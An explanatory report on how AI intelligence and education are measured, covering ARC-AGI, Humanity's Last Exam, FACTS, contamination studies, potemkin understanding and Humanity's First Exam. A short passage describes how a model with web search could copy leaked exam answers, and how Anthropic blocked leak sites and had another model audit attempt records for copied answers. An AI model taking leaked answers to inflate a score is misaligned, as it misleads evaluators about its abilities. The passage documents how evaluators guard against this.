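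The design can't support that conclusion. Reddy compared two ways of marking the same answers. Nobody gave the questions to a sample of people, so the study can't compare machines with people. It also included no factor analysis, so it can't show whether a machine's abilities group together as CHC theory would predict. The marking explains the gap in mathematics, as Reddy also says, because an answer in a full sentence fails an exact match with a bare number, whether a model or a person wrote it.

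The result for general knowledge looks like a mistake. An answer identical to the correct one must contain the right idea, so a working judge could not give it 25%. A fault in the marking program or the answer key is a much more likely explanation than Reddy's, which is that the whole framework is absurd. In the paper's own example, which contradicts its table, a model says that the capital of France is Paris and adds some history, so its answer fails the exact match but passes the judge. The abstract also describes the exact-match scores on general knowledge as close to zero in one sentence and as perfect in the next.

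The IQs are no more reliable. One calculation gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 121.4 and another gave it 80.7. GPT-5 got 100, although the judge had rated it above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities.

Reddy has a better argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. Psychologists often test short-term memory by reading out a string of digits and asking people to repeat it. Most people manage about seven, and their limit is informative because it also affects how well they can do a sum in their head. A language model can reread the digits in its context window, so a perfect score would mean much less. But not every memory test is trivial for a model. Hendrycks and colleagues also included tasks with sound, images and video, and GPT-5 earned only four of their ten points for working memory.

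### What a pass on a human test shows

Any test made for people may measure something different in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues assess whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people by using tests that reveal those abilities in people. But a machine may pass such a test without using the ability that a person would use. In 2023, GPT-4 scored above 100 on an IQ test, yet the scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for on-the-spot reasoning.

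Human tests also leave out knowledge that every test-taker already has. A written driving exam covers stopping distances and road signs, but not whether a child might run after a ball that has rolled into the road, or whether a lorry still exists after it passes behind a building. Examiners can assume that anyone old enough to drive knows these things. A machine could answer every question correctly without this knowledge, even though the exam is only a sensible test for people who have it.

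Hendrycks and colleagues treat a good result on one dataset as usually necessary but not sufficient for a pass, because their scheme is a collection of tasks that graders can reword. The scheme tests all ten abilities separately, so it doesn't assume that a system skilled at mathematics also has a good memory. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, because a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term storage and still be badly impaired.

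This answers much of the objection, but each ability is still tested with a few tasks that are assumed to stand for many. A 3,000-word story has to represent everything a person might need to remember about events, and a card-sorting task has to represent adapting to any change of rules. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are not exhaustive. A grader has to judge how much to vary the tasks before a pass is convincing.

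A system should get credit for an ability even if its method differs from a person's, but the method determines which changes will cause it trouble. A blind man who crosses town by counting turnings and listening to traffic knows the way as well as a sighted neighbour does. If roadworks close a street, though, he may get lost when the neighbour won't. A tester who looks only at what a system does therefore has to try many more changes to find the ones that make it fail.

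Hendrycks and colleagues consider method to some extent, since they ban external tools from the memory tests. The ban is hard to apply consistently, because a chain of thought makes up for poor reasoning much as a search engine makes up for poor recall. They tested GPT-5 in a mode that allowed a chain of thought. A future system might also consist of several programs, one of which stores memories. Switching off that program would be more like sedating part of a person's brain than taking away a notebook.

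A score of 100% could be good evidence that a system matches an educated adult. A lower score would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a capable system might work by means that the rules forbid. The best defence of banning these workarounds is a practical one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they break down on long tasks. That argument would no longer justify banning a notebook if a system could use one to handle months of accumulated work as well as a person does.

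### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill measure the wrong thing in a machine, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The system may still be unable to reason about anything else. People can also gain skill through practice, but the length of a human life limits how much.

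Two people may play a card game equally well even though one learned it in ten hands and the other in ten thousand. They would get the same score on a test of their play, but the one who needed ten hands is the better learner and would probably pick up the next game faster. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency in acquiring new skills. Measuring it requires accounting for what the learner knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from anything it had practised.

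By this standard, most of the tests in the last section favour a well-read machine. A model that has processed thousands of chemistry textbooks may do well on a chemistry exam, but the exam can't show how much reading the model needed. Chollet's solution was to test systems on tasks where reading is little help.

ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now runs his test as a series called ARC-AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle gives two to six examples of a small grid of coloured cells before and after some change, such as every shape falling to the bottom or everything except the largest object vanishing. The test-taker has to work out the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. This requires only basic notions such as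 objects and counting, and people can often see the rule quickly.

Even on ARC, developers could produce some skill through training. Cognizant, an IT services company, trained a 75-million-parameter model only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), it solved about 76% of the puzzles in the public test set after a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip. A person with that score could also read a newspaper, but this model can only fill in grids. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

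ARC-AGI-2 did not stay difficult for much longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24.03% in that year's contest, by a team that relied heavily on artificially generated training puzzles. A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple computer games. The player gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning. It must try things, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions on each level with those of a person playing for the first time:

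score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten players, and no level can score more than 100%. If the person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets 1%. The formula is meant to discourage trial and error, and it brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, since a slow learner loses marks even if it wins. The scoring is also harsh for people, since someone who takes one and a half times as many actions as the second-best player would score 44% on that level.

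At the launch, people had solved every game, but no leading model scored even 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25% and Grok 4.20 zero. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) quotes a critic who complained that ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low numbers. The scoring did exaggerate the gap between people and models but did not create it, because people won games that the models could not. Another experiment at the time fitted Chollet's argument well. Using software that people had written for one particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

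The scores rose quickly in the second half of 2026, according to the results that ARC Prize publishes:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
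| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The table gives one reason to doubt that a few tasks can represent many. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is within two points of Claude Fable 5.2 on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but 95 points behind it on the games of ARC-AGI-3, though people find both kinds of task easy. Part of the difference comes from the harsher scoring of the games, but a tester who had seen only the puzzle scores would have had little idea how either model would do on the games.

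Some of the differences come from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model writes. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.78%, with its own settings, which preserve the reasoning and summarise older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose to 38.3%. Chollet replied that software containing knowledge of the benchmark was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair as long as testers reported them and their cost.

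In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. The table above evidently uses the higher figure. The gap persists in newer models. Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 81.2%.

The higher figures seem a better guide to what people can do with these systems, since making a chess player forget his plan after every move would be a poor test of his skill. The standard harness remains useful for comparing models under identical conditions. By either measure, the best models went from scoring almost nothing to earning most of the available marks in about six months, on games they had to learn from scratch.

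Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state of play. This is hard to dismiss as the result of training for these particular games.

The scoring still leaves out part of what Chollet wanted to measure. It counts a player's actions inside the game but not the experience the player brings to it, which for a model includes an enormous amount of text and months of training. It also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a person's brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

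ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks, and the foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

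## When does a system count as educated?

A well-educated pharmacist remembers which common drugs are dangerous together. She learned this from teachers and reference books whose information had been checked. She can apply this knowledge to a patient whose mix of medicines she has never seen before, and she changes her advice when a new warning comes out. Her education consists of remembered facts, trustworthy sources, understanding, and the ability to keep learning. An artificial system could have some of these without the others. Facts are the easiest to test, because an examiner can write down the right answers in advance.

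### Exams that became too easy

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a popular exam for language models, came out in 2020 and has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota, the leading models passed 90% by 2024. The exam could no longer separate them, so researchers wrote harder ones. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has about 12,000 questions that demand more reasoning, and the top models now score about 91% on that too.

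GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions with four options each, so blind guessing would earn 25%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that people with PhDs in the subject got 65%. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

The hardest of these exams is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, nearly 1,000 people wrote them, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The two organizations looked for questions that no model of the time could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch.

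When Humanity's Last Exam launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 8.3%, and the exam's makers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the record in February 2026 was 48.4%, so the forecast was slightly too early. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 55.5%. A small part of that score may come from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety software passes flagged questions to it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions.

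Live Science adds that human experts score around 90% on HLE in their own fields. That sounds like a human baseline for the whole exam, but nobody is an expert in dozens of subjects. Suppose a chemist gets 90% of the questions in her specialty, which make up 5% of the exam, and guesses at the rest. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice. If each of those has five options, she gets a fifth of them right by luck, and her total is

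0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.24 × 0.20 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, roughly what o1 scored. A system with 55% could be well behind her in chemistry and still far ahead of her on the exam. If the standard is an educated adult, HLE is much too hard, and the best models passed any reasonable mark on the older exams some time ago.

HLE also mixes knowledge with reasoning. A question about the grammar of an ancient inscription requires a lot of knowledge, while a mathematical puzzle may require very little. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. Its current index uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions.

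### Recall of single facts

Other tests leave out the reasoning and check one fact at a time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google, part of a set of four tests of factual accuracy. A model must answer 2,104 questions without any tools. The makers started with questions that many users had shown interest in, then picked the least popular topics among them. They dropped any questions that were easy for a group of open models, and they required the answers to be in Wikipedia, so that every model's training data probably included them.

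A second test, with different questions, gives the model a search engine. These are some of the scores from December 2025, with a margin of about two points either way:

| Model | Recall, no tools | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

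GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, so newer models don't always recall more. The score is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so declining to guess lowers it as much as guessing wrongly. According to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests in March 2026, with 78.93% and 85.56%. Google's models lead a test that Google made, which is a reason to look at other tests too.

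Artificial Analysis has its own test, AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 private questions that models answer without tools. Its index subtracts marks for wrong answers, so a score of 40 doesn't mean 40% correct. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 40, seven points above the previous best. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its successor, Fable 5.1, attempted more questions but also gave more false answers, and its score stayed level.

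Cheng and colleagues give no scores for people. Most adults would probably do badly, because the test's makers deliberately chose less popular topics. A system can therefore recall far more facts than any educated person and still miss a quarter of the questions on a test like this one.

### Memorised answers

The test's 2,104 questions are meant to represent millions of facts. If a model has seen the answers to those questions, its score no longer shows how many of the other facts it knows. This contamination matters even though a model that learned a country's capital from a leaked answer sheet knows the same fact as one that learned it from an atlas.

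The simplest way to detect this is to keep some questions private and compare. FACTS has 1,052 public recall questions and 1,052 private ones. Suppose a model gets 64% of the public questions and 58% of the private ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,052 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,052) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 points. A gap of 6 points is nearly three standard errors, which luck would rarely produce, while a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. The comparison also assumes that the two halves are equally hard. The makers of HLE keep a private set for the same purpose.

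A tester can also use material newer than the model, or rewrite old questions. As already noted, scores dropped when researchers gave models fresh problems like those in GSM8K. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a more elaborate test of this kind on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They chose 20 puzzle rules that GPT-5.4 had used correctly in five different ways, such as writing a program for the rule and repairing a grid that broke it, and generated ten new sets of questions for each. GPT-5.4 failed at least one set for 15 of the 20 rules, usually within the first two sets.

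This looks like memorisation, and developers have trained some models on these public puzzles, but there are other explanations. Beger and colleagues picked rules that the model had passed once, and some of those passes must have been lucky. They also couldn't turn off the randomness in the model's answers. In two runs over all 400 puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed 185 and 188, but only 146 both times. So a tester who rewrites a question should also ask the original several times, to see how much the answers vary anyway.

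Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles. Models could handle 21% to 58% of the public puzzles in all five ways, but only 1% to 8% of the new ones. The researchers estimate that the new puzzles are harder, so they can't tell how much of the drop comes from contamination.

Models are also inconsistent on simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, found that the top five models got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on a single attempt. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeats and close variants of a question. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the difference because the questions are so new. A drop after questions are rewritten therefore shows that the original score was too high, but finding the cause takes more work.

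### Looking things up

Web search can also leak answers. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out that copies of HLE and articles about it appear in search engines, so a system may find the answers during the exam. According to a web summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic tried to prevent this when it tested Claude Mythos Preview by blocking known sites that discuss the exam. It also had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the records of every attempt, and marked an answer wrong if the system had taken it from such a site. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with search and other tools.

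Even without leaks, a score earned with search is weak evidence of stored knowledge. The FACTS scores suggest that recall and search performance can diverge widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 30 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on recall but about 9 points lower on search. The two tests use different questions, so the gap between a single model's two scores doesn't cleanly measure what search adds, but the reversal in rank is hard to explain if both tests measure the same thing.

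The ban on search is defensible, though one could argue that it's unfair because educated people look things up all the time, and a doctor who checks a dose is more careful than one who relies on memory. Search is much less useful to someone who doesn't already know the subject. The non-experts who took GPQA Diamond had the web and still scored only 9 points above guessing. A person needs some knowledge to choose the right search terms, recognise a good answer, and notice that something needs checking. The pharmacist won't look up an interaction between two drugs if it never occurs to her that they might interact.

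It therefore makes sense to run both tests and publish both scores. The test without tools is better evidence that a system is educated, since "educated" refers to the knowledge the system itself holds. The test with tools is a better guide for someone who wants to use the system at work.

### Vetted knowledge

None of these scores measures whether a system's knowledge comes from sound sources. Rosenbloom considers an agent educated if it has memories that its society has judged accurate. He adds that how educated a language model is depends on how carefully people selected its training text and how faithfully the learning algorithm reflects that text. A model trained mostly on the open internet seems to do badly on the first of these.

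A system trained on unvetted text can be educated in Rosenbloom's sense, because his definition doesn't depend on how the system acquired its memories. Suppose a model learned from thousands of web pages of mixed quality that salt lowers the freezing point of water. It holds the same accurate memory as a pupil who learned this from a textbook. The model also absorbed false claims from those pages, but the definition allows for false beliefs, which many educated people have.

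An educated person also usually gives a reference book more weight than a rumour. The FACTS tests don't measure this directly. Wikipedia supports every answer in the recall test, so a right answer shows that the model can recall a fact that appears in a fairly reliable source. The FACTS grounding test measures whether a long answer sticks to a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, at 74.2%. But a system that followed every document faithfully would repeat the mistakes in a bad one.

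An experiment on source reliability would have to change only the source of a claim. A tester could take 200 medical claims that specialists have settled and remove any that the system already answers with confidence. The tester would then present each remaining claim twice, once as the statement of a national drug regulator and once as an anonymous forum post. A system that takes account of sources should accept the claims more often when they come from the regulator. If it accepts them equally often from both, it is judging them only by how plausible they look.

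A harder version would set one good source against many poor ones, such as a large clinical trial against ten blogs that have copied the same error from each other. This matters for language models in particular, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting common text, including common mistakes. A system that accepted the trial's result would have shown some of the judgement that people expect from education. A system that repeated the blogs' error might still do very well on HLE, because its questions have settled answers and few blogs discuss them.

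### Explaining and applying

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes understanding as having a mental model that reflects the structure of the thing understood. Someone who understands bicycle brakes can say what will happen if the cable stretches, even if they have never had one stretch. The paper argues that understanding is useful to look for because it is quick to check. An employer can ask someone to explain the principle, say what would happen if one of the conditions changed, or work through a difficult case, instead of watching her work for a year. The paper also accepts that a person can get a perfect score on an exam without understanding the subject.

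Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that these quick checks work on people because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. A pupil who thinks that prime numbers are just the odd numbers will say that 9 is prime and 2 is not, so a teacher who asks about 2 and 9 will catch him. Formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that a human might have,

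if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

No person can answer the keystone questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept, but this guarantee holds only for people. If machines can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a machine might answer the keystone questions correctly and get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

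"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first had to define each concept. They then had to say whether given examples fitted it, write examples of their own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, about 211 out of 224. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing.

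Those three figures aren't on the same scale. Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 equal chance. The models got about 28% of those questions wrong. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the results, and halves all three figures to 28%, 20% and 20%. But the original paper's caption mentions doubling only for classification, so the error rates for writing and editing were probably 40%.

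The reply makes a stronger point about people. Students often memorise a definition and can't use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people on the tasks. This is a serious gap, because their main claim is that the models fail in ways no person would. They do give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and they found that adding several correct classifications to the keystone helped only modestly. The reply's author also guesses that people who could define a concept would fail less often than the models did.

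Some of the failures may not be failures of understanding. To write a Shakespearean sonnet, a model has to control rhyme and metre, and a person can know exactly what a sonnet is and still write a bad one. Burnell and colleagues note that language models take in text through a lossy process that makes spelling hard for them, and something similar could affect rhyme. A man deaf from birth might define rhyme perfectly and still choose the wrong words. But this can't be the whole explanation. In one example, GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. Models also failed in game theory, which doesn't involve rhyme.

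Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge their own output in a separate session. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its original output about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a newer reasoning system. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a different test, in which models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and then marked the answers. All these models are now well out of date.

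The five uses in Beger and colleagues' study were an attempt to bring the method to newer models. Each model saw a few examples of a grid puzzle and had to:

- write a program that carried out the rule
- judge whether five other examples followed it
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the public puzzles in the ordinary way. Gemini and Claude solved nearly the same share, but the share of puzzles on which Gemini passed all five tests was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude's.

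A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models' inconsistency is more striking. When a model wrote a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer on another test, that answer contradicted the program in about four out of five cases.

Beger and colleagues take this as evidence of potemkin understanding. However, each test took place in a new session, so the model never saw the program it had written. It had to work out the rule again from the examples and may have reached a different one the second time. A person with no memory of the earlier attempt might do the same. The researchers also ran most of the models with low reasoning effort, and nobody gave the five tests to a sample of people.

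The gap also varies widely by subject. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of whether models understand what other people think. For example, a model may correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, then predict that he will put it back on the shelf. On one set of questions, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% right when it had to apply them to behaviour and judgement. On another set, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and one model was slightly better at applying mental states than at recognising them. With further help, the models recovered some of the lost accuracy, so they had more of the ability than their first answers showed.

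Together, these studies give good reason not to accept a definition as proof of understanding. They give less reason to think machines misunderstand in ways people never do, because testing that claim requires human scores on the same tasks.

### Learning after release

Societies revise what they accept as knowledge, and an educated person has to keep up. For example, doctors may discover that a drug they considered safe damages the liver. A system whose training data ended before the discovery will keep calling the drug safe unless it searches the web or its developers update it.

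Burnell and colleagues point out that learning and memory can fail separately. A system that still calls the drug safe after being told about the discovery has failed to learn. If it gives the right answer on Monday but the old one on Friday, it has learned the fact but failed to retain it. They observe that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context window, and say that a robust system should acquire new knowledge over time and retain it.

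Many tests of learning cover only a single session. Beger and colleagues say they are testing whether a model can infer a rule from a few examples, not whether it goes on learning, and they show the model the examples again before each test. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that the best models can learn an unfamiliar game while they play it, but they don't show that the models would keep any of that improvement a week later.

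The story test in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme checks what a model retains in a later session, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storage. Software can now make a single session much longer. In the HLE test with tools, Claude Mythos Preview worked with a system that condensed its earlier material every 50,000 tokens (pieces of words), up to three million in all, much as a student continues from her own notes. This lengthens the session but does not change what the model will recall in the next one.

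A thorough test of lasting learning would start with something the system couldn't have met in training, such as an invented warning about taking two drugs together. Days later, in a new session, the tester would describe a patient who takes both and ask about something else. A system that had learned the warning would mention it without being asked. Burnell and colleagues list this kind of remembering, in which an event triggers an intended action, as a separate part of memory. They also include forgetting, the ability to discard outdated or wrong information. So the tester would next withdraw the warning and check a few days later whether the system had stopped giving it. The tester would also repeat some ordinary medical questions, in case the new lesson had damaged the system's earlier knowledge.

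Such a test would also have to include false lessons. A system that keeps learning from its users can permanently pick up an error, which a system with fixed weights can't. For example, a customer might insist that two drugs are deadly together when they are safe to combine. The system would need to judge its users' reliability at least as well as a pharmacist judges what customers tell her.

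## When does success on tests show competence?

A pharmacist who knows every dangerous combination of drugs may still hand over the wrong box once a week. She is educated about medicines, but her customers also need her to be competent. A test shows only what she did on one occasion, so an examiner judging her competence has to work out how much of the result came from her ability and how much from luck or the test conditions.

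### Performance and ability

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, the knowledge in the speaker's head, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. A tired person who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people often neglect this distinction when they compare humans with machines.

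A pharmacist who knows which box is right but picks up the wrong one is competent in Chomsky's sense, which is close to what most people call knowledge or ability. Her employer would not call her competent, because the job also requires her to work reliably. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance still helps in reading test results, because a bad score can come from something other than a lack of ability.

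Firestone's main example is infants, who drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. This may be because they have poor control of their hands, but a tester who watched them play might conclude that they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, so they seem to have known something about gravity that their play didn't show.

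A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their throats are unsuited to speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

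Firestone drew three rules from research on computer vision:

- *Give machines human limits.* Tiny changes to a photograph can make a program call a cat a dog, though people see no difference. But human eyes blur such fine detail. When researchers made the changes strong enough to fool programs that saw the picture through a model of the retina, people who glimpsed the pictures also made the mistake.
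- *Give people machine limits.* One program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle. It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- *Fit the task to the test-taker.* People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size they suddenly fail. Programs seemed to decline gradually instead. That was because the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. On patches chosen to suit programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

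One failure remained under all three rules. The vision programs of the time could learn to tell whether one shape was inside another, but they performed close to chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The programs had sharp enough images and chose between the same two answers as people did.

These programs are old, but the rules apply equally to language models. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, ARC Prize recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

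An incompetent system can also pass by luck. Suppose a test has ten true-or-false questions and a pass mark of seven. A system that guesses every answer has a 176 in 1,024 chance of passing, or about 17%. If a developer tries five such systems and reports only the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. More questions and repeated runs make a lucky pass much less likely, but they don't correct an unfair test, which gives the same wrong result every time.

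### Skilled adults and all adults

Even a fair and lengthy test needs a standard. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which was the starting point for the framework by Burnell and colleagues. It grades a system's performance against people:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
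| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scale grades narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the scale, lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow systems at level 4 and lists no general system at that level. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, at level 1 among general systems.

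For some tasks, comparing a system with skilled adults rather than all adults sets a much higher standard. Suppose one adult in 200 is an electrician, and every electrician wires a kitchen better than anyone else does. A system that matched the median electrician would outscore 99.75% of all adults, while a system at the 99th percentile of all adults would be worse than every electrician. On tasks that nearly everyone practises, such as reading a bus timetable, the two groups are almost the same people, so the choice between them matters little.

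Burnell and colleagues compare systems with ordinary adults who finished secondary school, so the same company has now published two standards. A system could score above the median for those adults on all ten faculties in the 2026 protocol without reaching level 2 in any trade. Morris and colleagues' standard suits an employer who would otherwise hire an electrician, while Burnell and colleagues' standard is better for finding out whether a machine has the abilities that people generally have.

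Level 2 is still an imperfect definition of competence, because a system can match the median skilled adult on a very hard task and still get most answers wrong. A percentile also ignores how bad the errors are. Two electricians who each make one mistake in fifty kitchens could rank equally, even if one leaves a socket cover loose and the other leaves a sink live. And because the ranking is based on overall performance, it gives little indication of whether someone fails on the easy jobs.

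### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to look for failures on easy tasks. They started with popular social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. From these and other examples, they listed 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule and adding up money, and wrote new questions to test them. The finished exam covers 20 of the skills.

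Each question had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and so easy that a leading model's failure would look absurd. At least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four attempts. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

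Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts. The models could not search the web or run code.

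Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both, with 97.8% and 92.4%, so it made at least one mistake in about ten of the 136 families. Claude Fable 5.2 got full marks on 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model on 18.6%.

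Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, these included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), but if those questions produced at least 73% of the errors, a question with an image was about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This is what one would expect if a model has misread the picture, since more reasoning won't correct the misreading.

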